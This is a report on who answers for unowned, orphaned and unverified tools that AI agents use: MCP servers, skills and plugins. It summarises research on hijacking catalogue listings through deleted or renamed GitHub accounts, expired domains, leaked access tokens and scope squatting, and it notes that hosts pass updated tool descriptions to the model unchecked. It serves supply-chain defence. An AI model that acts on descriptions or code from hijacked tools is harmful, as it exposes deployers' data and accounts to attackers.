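# Accountability for Orphaned and Unclaimed Tools Used by AI Agents

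## Unowned tools and the parties who might answer for them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. People who deploy agents seldom write all of these tools themselves and take many from public catalogues. Some catalogue entries have no known owner, some have an owner who no longer maintains them, and some describe the work of a person who never agreed to the listing. Accountability for such tools means deciding who has to check them, fix them, withdraw them and pay for the harm they cause.

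Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report 5 billion total downloads of the project's software kits, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Automated systems also download software, so these figures are a better guide to growth than to the number of people involved.

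### How a tool reaches an agent

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers one or more tools. Someone has to find it, often in a catalogue, and add it to the host, the application the agent runs in, such as Claude Code or Cursor. The protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the steps that follow. The host connects to the server and requests its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The host adds these to the model's context, the text the model works from, along with the tools of every other connected server. If the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model picks a weather tool and writes a call with the city and the units. The host intercepts the call, routes it to the right server and passes the result back to the model.

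The model chooses a tool using a description that the tool's author wrote, and the host runs it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the July 2026 specification, calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and call them without a person naming them. The page recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not require host makers to show a confirmation prompt. The list of tools may also change after the user has added the server.

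A local server runs on the user's own machine, while a remote server runs on someone else's and the host reaches it over the network. If the owner disappears, local code keeps working as before, with the same flaws. A remote server stops when nobody pays for the hosting, or it passes to whoever next controls its address, and neither event changes anything on the user's machine.

Some of what agents use doesn't involve a server. Agent Skills' *What are skills* defines a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts. An agent loads only the names and descriptions of its skills at startup and reads a skill's full instructions when a task matches. A skill's author can therefore influence an agent without writing any code.

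When a coding agent installs a tool it knows from its training data, it can also be hard to name anyone who chose the tool. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that agents install deprecated MCP servers this way, and that nobody is patching the high-severity flaws in them. The training data would not include a deprecation notice posted after that data ended.

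### Indexes, package registries and stores

An index, such as the website MCP Servers, lists tools whose code is hosted elsewhere. MCP Servers has more than 9,800 entries, both official and community-made. A package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, stores the code itself under a name and sends it to any machine that requests it. The operator of a store, such as the Chrome Web Store or Apple's App Store, also reviews submissions before making them public.

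Operators use these words loosely. The official MCP Registry, which the protocol's maintainers run, is an index. It holds no code, and its maintainers do not scan the code that its entries point to. Yet the project's README, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry* (2025), describes it as "like an app store for MCP servers". A deployer who took that comparison literally would wrongly assume that someone had reviewed the code.

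*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six MCP marketplaces and found that MCP.so and Cursor Directory mainly help people find tools, while some others also run servers for their users. An operator who runs a server has taken on part of a maintainer's job. The study's two-week crawl collected 17,630 entries, of which only 8,401 were valid projects; the rest included placeholders, inactive forks and repositories with no executable code. About 42% of projects appeared in more than one marketplace, so a tool with one author can have three or four catalogue operators.

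### Unclaimed, orphaned, unverified, malicious

People often conflate four conditions when they call a tool untrustworthy, but a tool can have any one of them without the others.

An *unclaimed* listing is an entry that the catalogue made itself and that no author has confirmed. Suppose a software company publishes its calendar server in the MCP Registry after proving that it controls its own web domain. A marketplace then copies the entry into its own database. This is normal practice: the maintainers, in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators*, expect marketplaces to scrape the Registry about once an hour. The company may never have heard of the marketplace. Its tool has an identified owner and a working maintainer, and only the copied listing is unclaimed. (Security reporters sometimes use the word for something else. The "unclaimed" references on 120 domains in TechRadar's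 *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, from August 2026, were names that nobody had registered and that an attacker could therefore take.)

An *orphaned* tool is one that people can still install or call but that nobody maintains. For example, a developer might publish a database server under her real name, prove her identity, then change jobs and stop answering messages. The tool is neither anonymous nor hostile, but the next flaw in it will go unfixed. Guo and colleagues found that 21.9% of the 8,060 valid servers in their sample had seen no activity for over a year. This measures orphaned tools only roughly, because a small finished tool may need no changes, and a maintainer can stop work the day after an update. Tools can also be orphaned when they are replaced. The protocol's maintainers once kept reference servers for GitHub, Slack, Postgres and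 Google Drive, which have since been replaced by the vendors' own servers, according to Brethof AI's *awesome-mcp-servers*. Anyone still running an old copy may be running an orphan, even though the company whose service it connects to is still in business.

A tool is *unverified* when nobody has checked who its publisher is or whether that person controls the source. A hobbyist might submit a recipe server to an index that asks for no proof and then fix its bugs every week. The tool is good, but users cannot tell whose it is. The name the server gives itself does not help, since two servers can use the same one, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification advises developers against relying on it to tell servers apart. Catalogues also rarely check the tools they list. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX, a security firm, found no marketplace vetting across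 15,465 indexed MCP servers, some of them on expired domains. If so, unverified status is close to normal for listed tools and is little reason to distrust any particular one.

A *malicious* tool is one that somebody built or altered to do harm. For example, an attacker might register a new domain, prove control of it and publish an email server that works well, gets regular updates and sends the attacker a copy of every message. This tool is claimed, maintained and verified. But verifying a namespace, the part of a tool's name that shows whose it is, only establishes that the publisher controls the name, not what the publisher intends.

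The conditions contribute to one another. An attacker can exploit an orphaned tool's lapsed domain, and an unverified name is easier to imitate. But they need different remedies. An author can claim an unclaimed listing in an afternoon, while an orphaned tool needs a new maintainer or a retirement date. An operator who treated all four conditions as malicious would delete thousands of working tools, but treating them all as missing paperwork would leave the attacker's email server running.

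### Six parties who might answer

| Party | Who that is | What they can do about a bad tool |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Whoever can change the code and is expected to fix it | Repair it, or announce that nobody will |
| Publisher | The person or organisation that put the tool into a catalogue under its own name | Release a fixed version, warn users |
| Catalogue operator | Whoever runs the index, package registry or store | Refuse, label or remove the entry |
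| Maker of the host application or model | The company whose program runs the agent, or whose model chooses the tools | Restrict what the agent may install, ask before each call |
| Deployer | The person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access | Withhold passwords and data, allow only chosen tools |
| End user | The person for whom the agent acts | Refuse a call, if the host asks |

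For an orphaned tool, the first row of the table is empty. For an unclaimed listing, the second is empty too, unless the operator who created the entry counts as its publisher, which seems a fair reading. Responsibility then tends to fall to parties further down the table, who know less and less about the code but control what the tool can access. For example, a deployer who has never read the email server's code still decided whether it could reach the company mailbox.

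One person or company can also fill several rows. A developer who writes a server for her own agent fills most of them. Anthropic makes the Claude models and the host application Claude Code, backs the official MCP Registry, and runs its own downstream registry, as Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* documents. Microsoft makes Visual Studio Code, another host, and owns GitHub, which owns npm. Microsoft and GitHub both back the Registry. When one of these companies describes a check as another party's job, that party is occasionally another part of the same company.

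### How the MCP Registry divides the work

The official Registry is the clearest example of how responsibility gets passed along, because its maintainers have written the arrangement down. The Model Context Protocol project's documentation describes the Registry as a store of metadata, which covers a server's name, its description, and where to find and how to start the program. The code stays in a package registry, so an entry for version 1.2.0 of a weather server, for example, might point to a package on npm. The maintainers themselves check only that a publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the server's name.

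The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry leave code scanning to others. Upstream, npm, PyPI and Docker Hub run their own scans on the packages they hold. Downstream, marketplaces and other aggregators "can" add security checks, ratings or curation. The maintainers also say that host applications should use these downstream catalogues instead of consuming the Registry directly. When the MCP project announced the launch in September 2025, it described the Registry's contents as "self-reported information" for downstream consumers to "massage and deliver to their end-users".

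There is a good case for this design. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues argue in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) that a registry without executable code gives attackers less to attack and relies on established systems for the rest. The design also spares a small group of maintainers from judging thousands of programs. Because anyone can filter a neutral list, a hospital and a hobbyist can apply different standards.

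The arrangement is weak because it contains permissions and expectations but few duties. Aggregators don't have to scan anything to use the data, and OX's finding suggests that the marketplaces largely do not scan. Remote servers create a second gap. A publisher can register a server that is reachable on the public internet but has no package on npm or anywhere else, which leaves the package registries nothing to scan. Any check then falls to the marketplaces, and after them to the host, the deployer and the user, who may not see a prompt.

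According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person who finds a malicious server should report it first to the package registry and then to the MCP Registry's maintainers, who can remove its entry under their moderation policy. Marketplaces that have already copied the entry do not have to remove it. The maintainers recommend that aggregators keep each server's status current, and note that aggregators "may prefer" to drop deleted servers. Publishers cannot delete their own entries.

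All this is officially provisional. The maintainers froze an early version of the interface in October 2025 so that others could build on it, but the documentation still carries a preview notice, and the working group's charter, on the Model Context Protocol site, lists a stable first version among its goals. The charter gives the group the mission of helping users "discover, evaluate, and install servers with confidence" but puts choosing between servers for them out of scope. The group can meet both terms only if someone downstream evaluates the servers.

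### The order of the decisions

Decisions about an unowned tool come in a rough order. Before anyone installs or lists it, someone has to find out whether a person or organisation takes responsibility for it. The catalogue operator then decides whether to list it and what proof an author must give to claim the entry. Next, someone has to review the tool and remove it if it fails. An approved tool can still change hands or behaviour, so someone has to keep monitoring it. When a maintainer leaves, others must find a successor or retire the tool, and the operator must decide whether a stranger may ever reuse its name. Certification can let buyers rely on some of these judgements. After harm occurs, courts have to decide who is liable under existing law, and rule-makers have to decide whether a marketplace for agent tools should divide responsibility differently.

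## Checking whether anyone stands behind a tool

Most of the evidence about who owns a tool is public, and a deployer or catalogue operator can gather it before anyone installs the tool. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort. A script can test a link or look up an account in a second, but a person has to judge whether a maintainer still answers users. The example here is a hypothetical listing for a server that reads invoices, which links to a repository named invoice-mcp under a GitHub account named harbour-dev.

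### The link and the account

If the GitHub link returns "not found", the repository is no longer at that address and whoever runs the index has not updated the entry. That is a good reason not to install the server, but it is weaker evidence that the owner has left, because owners also make repositories private or rearrange their folders. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 agent skills and found that 21,800 listed skills were no longer in the repositories their listings pointed to. Another 188 repositories had become private or required a login. A working link can also mislead, because the repository may be empty or GitHub may have redirected the request to a different account.

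The next check is whether harbour-dev still exists under that name. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes two ways a stranger could take over the listing without stealing a password.

GitHub makes the name of a deleted account available again after 90 days. A stranger can then register harbour-dev and create a new repository called invoice-mcp. The dead listing starts working again under the name users remember, but it now leads to the stranger's code.

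A takeover can also begin with a renamed account. Suppose the developer of invoice-mcp renames their account from harbour-dev to harbour-labs. GitHub forwards requests from the old address to the new one, so users of the listing still get the right code. But the name harbour-dev is now free. If a stranger registers it and creates a repository called invoice-mcp there, GitHub stops forwarding, and anyone using the old address gets the stranger's code. A link check passes both before and after the takeover. To catch the problem before the takeover, the defender has to compare the account in the listing with the account where the request ends up.

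### How many listings are exposed

Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six catalogues in late June and early July 2025. Two of the catalogues, npm and Smithery, host the servers' files. The other four are indexes, and over 99% of their 52,539 entries pointed to public GitHub repositories. They requested every link in the indexes and recorded whether it worked. They then looked up the account name from each link on GitHub. If no such user existed, they counted the name as available for anyone to register.

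| Index | Dead links | Empty repositories | Deleted accounts open to a stranger | Renamed accounts open to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP.so | 6.75% | 0.07% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 0% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 4.25% | 5 | 155 |
| Pulse MCP | 0.14% | 0.04% | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 1,379 links | | 212 | 304 |

Of the 1,379 dead links, 212 (15.4%) pointed to accounts that a stranger could register. In the other 1,167 cases the account still existed, so taking over the link would require access to that account. Another 304 servers had working links that GitHub was forwarding from an old, unclaimed account name. For 139 of these, the developer had listed the server again under the new name, so the index shows two entries for one tool, and a stranger could take over the old one.

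Checking for dead links is not enough. MCP Store has almost none, yet it has the most renamed accounts open to takeover and by far the most empty repositories. An operator who tested only for dead links would have judged it nearly the best maintained of the four.

Together the deleted and renamed accounts exposed 516 entries, about 1% of the 52,539. That percentage is rough because the indexes overlap, and Li and Gao probably counted some servers two or three times, both among the exposed and in the total. The true share of distinct servers is below 1% if exposed servers appear in more indexes than the average server, and above 1% if they appear in fewer.

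The test has two further weaknesses. GitHub also returns "not found" for an account deleted last week, whose name nobody can register until the 90 days have passed. And GitHub permanently retires the names of some popular repositories, so a stranger who gets the account name may still be unable to recreate the repository. To test for this in their study of skills, Holzbauer and colleagues registered the abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would accept the old repository names, without creating any repositories. Seven repositories, which 121 listed skills depended on, were open to takeover. They tested only repositories with five or more stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), so they will have missed obscure ones. They have kept the account names to stop anyone else from using them.

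Neither study counted attacks. Li and Gao measured how many listings a stranger could take over, but did not look for past takeovers.

Li and Gao also found a risk that none of the checks so far would catch. Among 5,659 sample configurations that developers had posted on MCP.so, they found nine GitHub access tokens, which work much like passwords. Five were still valid in July 2025. Anyone who copied a valid token could have changed the code in the owner's account, where the link, name and history would all still look right. Li and Gao reported the leaks to MCP.so and got no reply, but when they repeated the crawl, they found only one token, which had expired.

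A deployer can also check the wrong tool. Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in an added part, such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". The packages had different maintainers in 80.6% of the groups. Someone who looks up the invoice server under a slightly wrong name may find a responsive owner who has nothing to do with harbour-dev.

Li and Gao built the link, account and content checks into MCPInspect, a program that runs them before a user installs a server and then scans the code. Among servers from the four indexes, it flagged 833 with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions, most of which were demonstrations.

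### Signs that a maintainer has left

An account can exist for years after its owner has stopped work. GitHub lets owners archive a repository, which makes it read-only, and npm lets publishers mark a package as deprecated, which produces a warning when someone installs it. Either mark is good evidence that work has stopped, because somebody had to set it on purpose. Their absence means little, since a developer who changes jobs or loses interest may never set either. The warning also has to reach someone who will act on it, and the agents that Zorz described install deprecated servers anyway.

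People usually judge whether a tool is maintained by the date of its last commit, or saved change to the code, but that date alone is a poor guide. *MALTA* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the risk that a maintainer has abandoned a project, found archived repositories that had busy commit histories before they were archived. Combining commits with responses to proposed changes and popularity helped. With the archived mark hidden, the combined score rated only 2.9% of archived repositories as low risk.

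The most direct evidence that someone stands behind a tool is a person's recent reply to an issue, which is a bug report or question posted on the repository. The reply has to come from a person because automated accounts can close old issues and update dependencies for years after the maintainer has gone.

A lack of activity in a repository is hard to interpret, because its maintainer may have had nothing to answer. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) covers 28 repositories, 22 of them inactive, meaning they had no commit in 180 days. The inactive repositories had a median of 2.5 issues over their whole history, against 22 for the active ones, and the time taken to resolve issues did not clearly separate the two groups. A deployer who intends to rely on an inactive tool can post a question and wait a few weeks for a reply.

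### How many tools are inactive

Counts of inactive tools depend heavily on which tools researchers include and what they treat as activity. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) summarises earlier work by Hasan and colleagues, who studied 1,899 open-source MCP servers, using a ten-star minimum to exclude toy projects. They found more development activity than in ordinary open-source software. Surveys that include everything an index lists report much less activity.

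One figure from such a survey is unreliable. Guo and colleagues counted 21.9% of valid servers as inactive for over a year, but their crawl ended in September 2025, about ten months after Anthropic released MCP, so a server idle for that long would be older than the protocol. Their own filter should also have removed any project without a commit in the previous 12 months. Either the figure is a mistake or it measures something else. Their finding that 40.9% of servers had an update within 90 days is at least consistent with these dates.

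In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 remote server addresses from Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The main failures were "bad request" errors (18.9%) and internal server errors (16.7%), which Liu and colleagues attributed to failed deployments and compatibility conflicts. In those cases a machine still answered at the address, but the tool on it was broken. An orphaned remote tool would look like this from outside, although a maintained one can look the same for a week.

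In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, found much faster turnover. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed were live in July 2026, 41.6% had disappeared about 72 hours later. Padilla gathered candidates from eleven sources, including certificate logs and internet-wide scans, so the sample probably included many experiments that their developers never meant to keep running. Although this makes the result a poor guide to how long a properly listed server lasts, it is still a good reason to repeat the checks.

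Whether a local server starts is an even weaker sign. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which researchers collected 64,611 unique servers and got more than 37,288 (about 58%) running well enough to test. The rest were not necessarily abandoned. Liu and colleagues note that most MCP servers need a private access key or a third-party service, and even a well-maintained server may not run in a laboratory without its key.

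No comparable count exists for skills, and one probably would not mean much. Developers usually share skills by copying the folder from one repository to another. *Skill Constellations* (2026) traces 2,193,119 such adoptions on GitHub, and the copies carry no version number or record of their source. A copied skill may therefore sit in a busy repository whose owner did not write it and does not know who did. Activity in that repository is evidence about the owner's other work, not the skill. The original author may have fixed a flaw months ago without the fix reaching the copy. Stars do not help locate the original either, because almost all copies come from a few repositories, which are not the most starred.

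### Who holds the domain

For a remote server, the domain matters more than the repository, because whoever controls the domain decides which machine answers the agent. Public registration records often omit the owner's name, but they show when the current registration began. If an index listed the invoice server in March and the domain's current registration began in August, the original registration lapsed and somebody registered the name again. Selling a domain does not change this date, so the check misses a takeover by purchase.

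In a report published by late September 2026, OX Security examined 15,465 listed MCP servers, which shared 5,095 distinct hostnames (full network addresses, such as a company's "tools" subdomain). According to the company's article in The Hacker News, 2.3% of the hostnames no longer resolved to any machine's address. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

That makes about 117 dead hostnames. The remaining 111 or so may be on domains whose owners still pay for them but have switched off one subdomain. A stranger generally cannot claim such a subdomain. Some hostnames serve several listings, so the number of affected listings could be higher. OX also found that 0.45% of hostnames, about 23, ran through consumer tunnelling services, which expose a program on a personal computer to the internet. The tunnelling company owns the domain, so looking up the owner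 reveals nothing about the person running the tool.

OX sells security products, and its article ends by advertising a webinar, so it has an interest in alarming readers. The scope of its count is also unclear, because the article gives the number of registries as five, while Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, names three: the official MCP Registry and the marketplaces of GitHub and Cline, a coding agent. Still, dead hostnames are easy to count, and the figure is modest. Li and Gao's academic study, done a year earlier with a different method, also put the weak points at a low single-digit percentage.

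A skill can depend on a domain that its author never owned. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports research by the firm Manifold Security, which found that some placeholder domains, the addresses writers use as stand-ins in examples, now lead to scams. The redirects were cloaked and the researchers observed them on macOS, so someone checking from another kind of machine may see a harmless page.

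### Why one percent is enough

Most tools open to takeover have few users. Among the hijackable skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found through one marketplace, Skills.sh, the median had 25 downloads. But an attacker would start with the most popular, which had 2,032. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) contrasts hijacking with publishing a malicious tool under a lookalike name, which works only if a user mistakes it for the real one. Malicious code in a hijacked repository reaches existing users as a routine update from a source they already trust.

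Websites can go on trusting a domain long after its original owner has given it up. *An Abandoned CDN Domain Was Re-Registered. Thousands of Sites Still Call It* (2026), a vendor's article in The Hacker News, describes a domain that a content delivery network, a service that supplies files to other websites, had let expire. Someone registered it in July 2025. Thousands of websites, code repositories and documentation pages still contain its addresses, and their owners received no notice because nothing on their side broke. In 2024 the domain polyfill.io also changed hands, and more than 110,000 sites that loaded a script from it began to send some mobile visitors to other sites.

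Agents are at least as exposed. An agent keeps calling a remote server whose address is stored in a configuration file that people seldom reread. A person might notice that a website looks different under new ownership, but an agent receives a new list of tools and works from that. In 2025 Li and Gao tested four hosts, Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and found that none validated updated tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

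Buying expired domains is also an established trade. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* cites the security firm Infoblox, which found that buyers picked up about 65,000 lapsed domains a day between January and June 2026. Infoblox estimates that one group has spent more than $7 million on expired domains for their reputation and leftover traffic. A domain that a few dozen company agents still call would be worth more to such a buyer than its price.

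### When the running code is not the public code

All the repository checks assume that the agent will use the code on GitHub. For a local server, the deployer can make sure of this by building the program from source. Nobody outside can do so for a remote server, because the program runs on a machine that only the operator controls. According to the OX article, a code review covers what the developer published, "not what the server runs".

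The difference is often innocent. According to Padilla, the operator may run an older or newer version than the public one, wrap the program in other software or change its settings. But a dishonest operator could publish a harmless invoice reader and run one that copies every invoice.

A deployer can partly check whether the running server matches the repository by connecting to it from an isolated machine and comparing the tools it lists with those in the repository. An extra tool or a reworded description is a reason to ask the operator about it. A matching list is weaker evidence, because two programs can offer identical tools and handle the data differently. If the invoices are confidential, it is safer for the deployer to host a copy built from reviewed source. The deployer then has to apply fixes and still depends on the maintainer at harbour-dev to produce them.

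## How tools get listed, claimed and tied to an owner

The developer at harbour-dev may never have heard of the catalogue that lists invoice-mcp. A catalogue entry is evidence of ownership only if the catalogue's operator asked for proof before listing the tool, and operators differ widely in what they ask for. Some list whatever they can find, and some of these then invite authors to claim their entries. Others accept a tool only from someone who controls its source, and the big app stores accept only publishers whose legal identity they have checked.

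### What speaks for each policy

Scraping, or collecting entries automatically from public sites, gives users the most complete list because it includes good tools whose authors would never fill in a submission form. But only the operator takes responsibility for a scraped entry, and nobody tells the operator when a tool's repository moves, which probably explains some of the dead links that Li and Gao counted.

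Catalogues that accept submissions from anyone can also list a tool without its author's involvement. In *Glama clones your repo. Smithery proxies your HTTP*, Furås describes an afternoon spent trying to list one server in three catalogues. For MCP.so, the submitter proposes adding a line to a public file with a name, a link and a one-sentence description. The entry appears once the site's maintainer accepts the change. Nobody scans the tool or checks that the submitter helped write it.

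An operator who lets authors claim their entries keeps the wide coverage and gives authors a way to correct them. But authors have to find the entry first, and a developer who has lost interest won't bother. A claimed entry is some evidence that the tool had an active owner when the claim was made.

When a catalogue's operator requires submitters to control a tool's source, every entry starts with someone who was able to fix the tool on the day they submitted it. The official MCP Registry takes this approach. GitHub's catalogue builds on the Registry, and GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers to publish there and then email GitHub to ask for inclusion. Such catalogues miss many tools, including any that lost their maintainer before anyone submitted them, but that may be an advantage in a list of programs that agents will run.

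Checking a publisher's legal identity gives the operator, and sometimes a court, a named person to pursue. But publishers have to spend money and fill out paperwork, and the check excludes people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### How Glama comes to have unclaimed entries

Glama, one of the larger MCP catalogues, appears to follow two of these policies at once. On its methodology page, Glama says that people may submit only servers whose source they control. The maintainer signs in through GitHub, and Glama confirms that they have write or admin access to the repository. But other Glama pages invite authors to claim existing entries, which suggests that verified maintainers did not submit every entry.

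The rule applies only to submissions, and Glama also adds entries itself. According to the same methodology page, Glama republishes everything in the official MCP Registry. Furås reports that Glama also searches public GitHub repositories for code that looks like an MCP server, and that Furås's own server was listed without being submitted. This is one developer's account, but the claim procedure would make little sense without entries of this kind. The methodology page is therefore wrong, or at least badly worded, where it puts the ownership check before every listing.

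The publisher of a server copied from the Registry has proved control of a namespace to the Registry's maintainers, though not to Glama, while the author of a scraped server has not had to prove anything. Glama tries to build each open-source server and leaves those that fail out of its search results, but their pages stay online.

### Claiming an entry on Glama

Suppose the developer of invoice-mcp finds it on Glama and wants control of the entry. *What is glama.json?*, a page of Glama's documentation by punkpeye, explains how to get it. If the repository belongs to the developer's personal GitHub account, signing in to Glama with that account is enough, and Glama links the two automatically.

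To claim a repository that belongs to an organisation's account, the developer adds a file named glama.json to its top folder, because signing in does not work for these repositories. The file contains the address of a format description and a list of maintainers' GitHub usernames. When the developer then starts the claim on Glama's site, Glama reads the file. The claim fails if the developer's username is missing or the file contains a syntax error.

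A successful claim lets the developer change the name and description, configure the image Glama uses to build the server, see usage reports and be notified of reviews. The benefits punkpeye lists do not include removing the entry, and the page offers no way for an author who objects to a listing to refuse it.

A username in glama.json shows that someone with write access to the repository put it there. That person could be a junior colleague or a thief using one of the live access tokens that Li and Gao found in public configurations. The evidence can also go out of date, because Glama picks up changes to the file only when someone repeats the claim process. If colleagues delete a departed maintainer's name, Glama may not register the change.

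Because the claimant configures the build, the program that Glama tests may differ from the one that people use. Furås's real server runs remotely, and Glama refused a build that only connected to it. Furås therefore wrote a local stand-in that lists the same 13 tools but answers any call by pointing to the hosted service. Furås did this openly and for a sensible reason, but Glama's grade for the server's tools applies to the stand-in.

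### Proving a namespace to the MCP Registry

The MCP Registry ties each server's name to an account or a domain. A developer with the GitHub account alice publishes under io.github.alice, and the holder of example.com publishes under com.example, with the parts of the domain in reverse order. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes three ways to prove control of the account or domain.

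For the GitHub proof, the developer runs a login command in the Registry's publishing program, which prints a link and a code. The developer enters the code on GitHub, and GitHub confirms to the Registry which account approved the login. The Registry then lets the developer publish under that account's name. Only someone with GitHub's Owner role in an organisation may publish under the organisation's name. Previously, any member could do so, and could therefore overwrite the organisation's entries. The ordinary login command cannot currently read organisation roles, so owners have to publish through GitHub's automation service or with a specially scoped access token.

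The domain proof uses a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The developer keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a TXT record, a line of text in the domain's public DNS settings. At login, the publishing program signs the current time with the private key, and the Registry uses the public key from the domain to check the signature. An outsider can't log in by copying the public key, because only the private key can produce a valid signature.

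The HTTP proof works the same way, except that the developer puts the public key in a file at a fixed address on the domain's website. The Registry fetches the file from its own machines and does not follow redirects to another site.

A publisher whose entry points to a package also has to prove control of that package. According to Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements*, a copy of the official rules, the package must be in one of a short list of public registries and contain metadata that proves ownership. For npm, the Model Context Protocol publishing guide asks the developer to add an mcpName field to the package with the server's name in the Registry. This prevents a stranger from presenting somebody else's npm package as their own. It also prevents anyone from listing an orphaned package as it stands, because adding the field takes a new release and only the missing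 maintainer can make one. A stranger who wants to list the tool has to copy the code into a new package and publish it under their own name.

| Proof | What the claimant controls | Who else might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Glama sign-in | The personal GitHub account that holds the repository | Someone who has broken into the account |
| Glama's glama.json file | Write access to the repository | Any colleague with write access |
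| Registry, GitHub | The account, or the Owner role in an organisation | Someone who registers the name of a deleted account |
| Registry, DNS | The domain's settings | A later buyer of the domain, or the holder of an old key |
| Registry, HTTP | One file on the domain's website | A contractor who runs the website |
| Registry, package field | The right to publish the package | Someone with a stolen publishing token |

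The documentation describes GitHub namespaces in terms of usernames. If the Registry identifies owners by username alone, a stranger who registers harbour-dev after its owner deletes the account also gets the right to publish under io.github.harbour-dev. For domains, the Registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's records, so a former employee who kept a private key could still log in until somebody removes the matching record.

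These proofs let a user tell that two servers under the same namespace come from whoever holds that account or domain, which is especially useful when a familiar company owns the domain. They don't reveal the publisher's legal name, competence or intentions.

The ownership proofs may also not cover every part of an entry. Glama's *MCP Registry Server* is the page for a remote server that gives access to the official Registry's data. The server's name begins with ai.com.mcp, which stands for the domain mcp.com.ai, but its repository field names the official Registry project, so the page displays that project's 6,314 stars. The Registry's additional publishing rules cover the namespace and the package but include no check on the repository link, and a remote server has no package. The domain holder and the repository's maintainers may therefore be different people. Glama invites the author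 to claim the entry by verifying "the domain or GitHub account it belongs to", which does not settle whether the author is the domain holder or the repository's maintainers.

### Squatting on ClawHub

Squatting means registering a name that users will associate with somebody else. Ownership proofs prevent it only if a catalogue's operator applies them to every entry. In June 2026, researchers found a catalogue whose operator had not done so.

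ClawHub is the registry of plugins and skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent program. According to ClawHub, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old can publish there. Many plugin names start with an owner's name, called a scope, as in @owner/package-name. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the scope must match the publishing account. For example, only the @openclaw account can publish @openclaw/dronzer.

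*Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) quotes findings from the security firm Manifold Security. Of 1,508 plugins in the catalogue, 557 had a scope. Twenty-three of those, about 4%, used the @openclaw or @clawhub scope but belonged to unrelated accounts, and all 23 could execute code. One was called @openclaw/security-gate, which a cautious user might install for protection. Manifold's researchers reviewed all 23 by hand and found no malicious code.

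ClawHub had a rule reserving official scopes, but Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that its operators had not applied the rule to every package published earlier. Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and ClawHub had unlisted the plugins by 19 June, according to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. Some of the publishers may have used @openclaw only to mean "works with OpenClaw". One account, bibaofeng, owned at least two of the plugins, both under @clawhub.

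ClawHub's staff also settle disputes over names. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists the evidence they accept, such as a project's GitHub history, proof of domain ownership, a trademark or control of the same scope on npm. A claimant files the request as a public GitHub issue and can ask for a private channel for sensitive documents. Staff may transfer the name, rename or hide the existing plugin, add a redirect, or refuse the claim. They consider how many people already use the disputed plugin, so the party with better evidence of ownership does not always get the name.

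A human reviewer can recognise that a name belongs to a company even if someone else registered it first, which an automatic proof cannot do. The MCP Registry avoids much of this work by using names that GitHub and the domain system have already assigned, but it also inherits disputes over those names. SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting* explains that npm gives scopes to whoever registers them first, with no trademark check. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported 33 malicious npm packages under scopes that imitated real companies' internal names, so imitated names can be dangerous even though the ClawHub plugins were harmless.

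### AI editors that recommended unclaimed names

Squatters benefit most when a trusted program sends users to an unclaimed name. Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity are code editors with built-in AI agents, all based on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Microsoft's licence bars them from its extension marketplace, so they use Open VSX, a catalogue run by the nonprofit Eclipse Foundation. But their developers had kept Microsoft's built-in list of recommended extensions, some of which did not exist on Open VSX.

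The security firm Koi described the consequences in *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January. A developer who had the PostgreSQL database installed would see the editor recommend a PostgreSQL extension. Anyone could register that extension's publisher name on Open VSX and upload anything under it. Koi registered six of the missing extensions before anyone else could and uploaded placeholders, labelled as such, with no icon or function. Koi counted more than 1,000 installs, over 500 of them of the PostgreSQL placeholder.

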